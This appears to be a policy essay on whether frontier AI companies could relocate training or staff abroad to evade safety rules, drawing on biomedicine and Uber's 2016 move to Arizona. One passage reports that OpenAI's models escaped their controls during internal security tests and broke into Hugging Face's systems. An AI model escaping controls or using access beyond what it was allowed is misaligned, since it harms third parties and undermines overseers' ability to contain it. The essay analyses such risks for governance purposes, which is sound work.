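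Policy can also change faster than a company can build. The US government eased chip sales to China in January 2026, then tightened the rules on remote use of chips that November. The Treasury and the National Security Council, both close to the president, wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). White House attention makes a quiet exit less likely for now, but a company that moves gradually could wait for a more relaxed administration.

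Staff are harder to keep in a country than chips. Woodruff accepts that people can leave with their private money but doubts that they could catch up using only what they remember. Mistral's founders left the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 and have built a substantial company, though it has not overtaken the American leaders. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, left in late 2025 to start a company in Paris, which had raised about $1 billion by March 2026. Neither case involved moving a company abroad, so the powers that Woodruff describes hardly applied.

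A company founded abroad still needs chips, and most of the best ones come from Nvidia, so Washington could restrict its growth by limiting chip exports. The US government has had little reason to do this to French companies. A Paris start-up also faces stricter safety rules than it would in most American states, because the EU's AI Act applies from its first sale in Europe. A company that started in a Gulf state and sold only to governments outside the US and Europe would need an American licence for its chips, but neither the American state safety laws nor the AI Act would apply to its models.

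## Do the biomedical findings hold for AI companies?

A frontier AI company that wants American and European customers is in roughly the same position as a drug company that wants FDA approval. Both can do much of their work elsewhere, but they still have to meet the requirements of the places where they sell. The other safeguards in biomedicine have counterparts in AI. Most of these are weaker, but control over chips is stronger than any power a health regulator has.

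### The period before release

Unlike a drug in storage, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past their controls during internal security tests in 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Market rules mostly apply after a model has been trained and used internally. A company needs no government approval to release a model in the United States or the EU. China requires a security assessment before some chatbots open to the public, but it exempts models that a company uses only internally. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released. This testing would still not cover the earlier months of training and use by staff.

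OpenAI has begun to treat those months as a separate risk. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Models are trained offline, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

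These are the company's own rules, and its legal duties cover less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Drug regulation has a similar gap, since the FDA may never hear of a first-in-human trial that a company ran abroad and then abandoned. The gap is somewhat narrower in AI because California and New York require large developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use, though the developers write those summaries themselves.

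*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes the proposal closest to an IND. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Staff could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. A drug company must wait 30 days after filing an IND, but FDA reviewers spend that time reading the animal results and the trial plan. A hash shows only which model the company filed, so the benefit would depend on who saw the test results and whether they could object. The rule would also have to cover every office, or staff in London could start using a model while staff in San Francisco waited.

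### Money and chips

NIH could set conditions on coronavirus research in Wuhan because it was paying for some of it through EcoHealth, which could not do without federal money. Frontier AI companies need few grants. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Government contracts give officials a little influence. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but companies with billions in revenue could do without them.

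AI companies need chips, and US export licences already set conditions on many of the best ones after they leave the country. Washington could make a safety plan or outside testing a condition of a licence for a data centre in the Gulf. So far its conditions have dealt mainly with who may use the chips. Cloud providers could also write safety terms into their contracts, as drug sponsors do with contract research organisations. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have large investments in the AI developers that rent from them, so they would be policing companies whose success they profit from.

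### Who may inspect

The FDA cannot force a foreign hospital to admit its inspectors, but it can refuse the hospital's data if they are kept out. The nearest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's power over general-purpose models on the EU market. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to its source code, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers apply wherever the model was trained, so an inspector could examine a model trained in Texas without going there.

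Chinese regulators can inspect AI services offered to the public in China and require an explanation of the training data. California's SB 53 requires disclosures but gives state officials no general right to enter a laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) supports the law's approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while officials check their claims, but says the state needs a stronger capacity for evaluation. Britain has some of the most experienced government evaluators, but the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute is not trying to impose requirements. The institute has to rely largely on companies' cooperation.

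Independent evaluators have mostly tested models before release and from outside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a newer arrangement that would give independent assessors much the same access as employees. Company chief executives have promised to accept it. GovAI recommends that the assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They could learn more than FDA inspectors do on a visit, because they could watch a company's practice over months instead of comparing its documents for a week. But a company can withdraw its invitation, and if it also pays the assessors, they will have the same conflict of interest as the environmental auditors in Gujarat.

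### Company rules, staff and host governments

AI researchers have no medical licence to lose, and no professional society in AI has a committee system as detailed as the one embryo researchers use. When AI researchers move to an office abroad, the main rules they bring are their employer's. These rules have an advantage over local ethics review because a company's safety framework usually applies to a model rather than a site, so in principle it covers the same model in Texas and Abu Dhabi.

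A partner that owns the Abu Dhabi data centre, however, is bound only by its contract. The AI company can also change its own rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development if a model reached the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company did not plan to release it. It also let OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of the internal safety group. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model might have reached that level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was then rewriting the framework and adding monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%. These changes suggest that OpenAI is tightening its rules, but the same people could loosen them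 later.

Host governments are less equipped to oversee frontier AI than biomedical research. States such as Texas, Tennessee and Louisiana can regulate a data centre's land, power and pollution, but they have no agency with experience of testing frontier models, and there is no public sign that Abu Dhabi has one. This matters less than a weak ethics committee does in a drug trial, because a patient has to be in the hospital, whereas an evaluator in London can test a model running in the Gulf if the company allows it. A host's most useful power may be its ability to cut the electricity or enter the building, which nobody elsewhere can do.

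### Uber's move to Arizona

No frontier AI company has moved its main research to escape a safety rule, so the closest precedent is self-driving cars. In December 2016 California told Uber that it needed a permit to test its cars on public roads. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and Uber argued that its cars didn't qualify because an employee was always watching. California revoked the cars' registrations. *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) reported that a fleet left for Arizona on 22 December.

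The permit was cheap, and about 20 other companies already had one. But Arizona had lighter rules, and Somerville and Sage report in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* that Governor Doug Ducey promised Uber "open arms and wide open roads". Quartz reported that Alphabet had also taken cars there earlier that year, after a dispute with California over whether test vehicles needed a steering wheel, pedals and a licensed driver. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 but kept a large operation in Arizona, with 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe a year later.

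On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident investigators' report, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking to the operator when a crash had become unavoidable. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

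Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Most of these failures came from Uber and did not depend on the state. Its self-driving unit had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. In the six months before that change and the months after it, the unit caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked video of the operator in the crash. The unit was based in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania had no guidance for such tests either.

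| State | Rules in March 2018 for tests with a person in the car | Rules by November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permit, operator training, earlier tests in controlled conditions, crash reports | Broadly the same, with new rules for cars without an operator |
| Pennsylvania | No state testing guidance | Voluntary permit, with state review of each application |
| Arizona | No application; ordinary traffic law | No change |

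The move to Arizona removed a review in which an official could have asked questions. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor. But California's rules might not have prevented the death. The state's permit allowed a single operator, and Uber already ran a three-week training course with closed-track exercises, so it might well have passed the review. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had shown how well state rules work.

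The crash changed Uber and its home state, Pennsylvania, more than it changed Arizona, which had welcomed the company. Uber stopped testing everywhere the next day. It restarted in Pittsburgh that December with two people in each car, a separate safety department and a limit of 25 miles per hour. Pennsylvania published its guidance four months after the crash and told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Arizona suspended Uber but still let other companies test as Uber had.

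### Comply, evade or leave

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes moves like Uber's as part of a game between governments and technology companies. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. The company then complies, leaves the market, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity elsewhere while hoping to keep its customers. If the company evades the rule, the government either accepts this or extends the rule to conduct abroad.

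Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where courts accepted the copying as fair use. It could then avoid European copyright law, which covers only copying done in Europe, while showing the results to Europeans. Microsoft stored emails in Ireland, and an appeals court held that US investigators could not obtain them with a warrant. That protection ended in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires US companies to hand over data wherever they keep it.

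The article has no equations, but a simple one shows when moving pays. Suppose complying costs C, moving costs M, and there is a probability p that the government will later extend its rule so that the company has to comply anyway. The expected cost of moving is then M + p × C, which is less than C only if:

M < (1 − p) × C

If compliance costs $100 million and the company thinks there is a 60% chance (p) that the rule will follow it, moving pays only if the cost of the move (M) is less than $40 million. If a rule covers everyone who sells in a market from the start, p equals 1, so moving never pays while the company still wants those customers. For Uber, M was the price of some truck journeys, and p was close to zero because California can't regulate Arizona's roads.

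This helps explain why Lancieri and colleagues find evasion fairly rare even among digital businesses, which can move easily. The EU's AI Act applies to models trained elsewhere, but it may leave a gap over copyright. It is unclear whether European copyright law covers training abroad, which gives companies a reason to train outside the EU. Companies may also be able to get around the Act without moving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines how they could respond to it with "avoision", keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

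Incentives change when countries compete for companies. A host that gains jobs and tax revenue from a newcomer has a reason to keep its rules light, and other countries bear part of the resulting harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland's treatment of technology companies as an example. They expect AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation among allies, and warn that companies could play governments off against each other.

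### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The EU kept the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year and others on the continent later.

California responded differently to the warnings about SB 1047 in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, but Newsom said he vetoed it because it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. It is therefore unclear how much the warnings themselves mattered. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, the company denied that it planned to leave. The next month, the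 attorney general got it to promise to stay.

In 2026 the leading companies began asking for more regulation at home. In August OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October Anthropic proposed that the state be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Newsom had asked a working group to consider an emergency shutdown power (Constantin 2026, *Newsom pitches an AI kill switch for California*), although he had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which contained a shutdown requirement.

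A report that Newsom commissioned went further in November. Hashim and colleagues say it proposed emergency shutdown orders, independent monitors in laboratories and a power to limit AI systems that improve AI. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it with the legislature from January. A company also risks little by asking for regulation before there is a bill, and large companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals.

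Predictability may matter to AI companies as much as leniency. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that after the federal government suspended two Anthropic models in June, executives who had supported deregulation complained that its improvised measures were worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Austria has tried to attract leading AI laboratories by offering legal stability. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, questions whether this stability can make up for the lack of American computing power.

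### Where the comparison fails

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them to another suitable data centre, whereas a clinical trial depends on particular patients and doctors. A strict rule about where a company trains its models therefore protects the public only while the weights stay where they are. Once a developer publishes them, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, no regulator can recall every copy.

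Harm from AI can also cross borders much more easily than harm from a drug trial. The children in Kano bore the risks of the Trovan trial, and Nigeria's government was responsible for those children. A model trained in one country could help an attacker in another damage a hospital in a third. Pathogen research is a closer comparison, because an outbreak can spread beyond the laboratory. The usual argument that a host country should decide which risks to accept is weaker for AI and pathogen research, since people elsewhere bear some of the risks.

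Leading AI companies are easier to supervise because there are few of them. The FDA has roughly 100 clinical research inspectors for a vast number of trial sites, but the same number of inspectors would be enough to place a dozen in each of eight leading AI companies. But a single failure matters more in AI. Regulators can discard a careless hospital's data, but they may not be able to undo the harm from a dangerous model. They would also have to recruit from the companies they supervise, because few other places train people in this work.

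Biomedicine has no equivalent to the concentrated supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most leading AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a government with influence over these two companies can affect laboratories almost everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues expected the shortage of chips to ease sooner than the shortage of good training data, which would weaken this control. Rules based on computing power can also miss progress that comes from other methods, as Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. His premise that larger training runs were reaching their limits has not held up, but a company that learns to train an equally capable model with fewer chips still becomes harder to control.

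AI also lacks an agreed standard like GCP. The FDA can accept a trial from Poland because both countries expect the same consent, records and monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies share features such as conditions for halting development, but each takes its own approach. The AI Security Institute hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards. Until then, a government can't easily tell whether a safety test in another country was good enough, and a company that moves has no common minimum to meet.

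### Is the fear of relocation exaggerated?

One argument is that the risk of AI companies moving abroad is exaggerated. Companies have threatened to leave California and Europe, yet their headquarters and customers are still there. They need American chips, and Woodruff argues that Washington could stop a wholesale departure. Laws based on where a company sells its products apply wherever it trains its models. Stem cell research also survived the 2001 funding limits without the exodus many scientists had expected. On this view, lawmakers who weaken a bill because companies might leave are giving up safety to prevent something that rarely happens.

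People who worry that regulation will drive AI companies abroad can reply that nobody has tested this properly. Until 2026 most AI rules required little more than companies already did, so they had little reason to leave. A company can also move just one risky stage of its work to an office abroad, as John Zhang did when he made an embryo in New York and transferred it in Mexico, and outsiders might never know. Threats to leave can weaken a law even if nobody moves, and a new company can start in a place with looser rules.

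Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of move. Whether a move puts a particular rule at risk depends on what the law attaches that rule to.

| The rule applies because of | How a company could escape | What that would cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is incorporated | Reincorporate elsewhere | Mostly legal fees |
| Where its staff work | Transfer the work to another office | Some staff, some delay |
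| Where it trains models | Build or rent computing elsewhere | Large sums, and often a US chip licence |
| Where its customers are | Stop selling there | All revenue from that market |
| Whose chips it uses | Find another supplier | Probably its place at the frontier |

If lawmakers worry most about training and internal use, they could apply their rules to any company that sells in their territory and cover its unreleased models too. California or the EU could make outside assessment at every site a condition of sale, without sending inspectors abroad. Violations would be hard to prove because officials would have to find out about models the company had never released. Embedded assessors and protected whistleblowers would help, but only if the protection also applied at foreign offices.

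When a company threatens to leave a state over a rule, legislators can ask whether leaving would mean losing customers there. If so, the threat is probably weak. If the rule covers only staff or laboratories in the state, the company could move that work and keep selling there, so the threat deserves more attention. Even then, changing what the rule covers may be better than dropping it.

Reincorporating in another state is weak evidence about an AI company's approach to safety unless it ends a charitable or public benefit duty. Moving training abroad matters more. If a company builds in the Gulf for cheap energy, it could show that it isn't seeking lighter rules. It could write its safety framework into contracts with local partners and give the same assessors access there as at home. Host governments without their own evaluators could require that access before approving the site, and Washington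 could make it a condition of the chip export licence.
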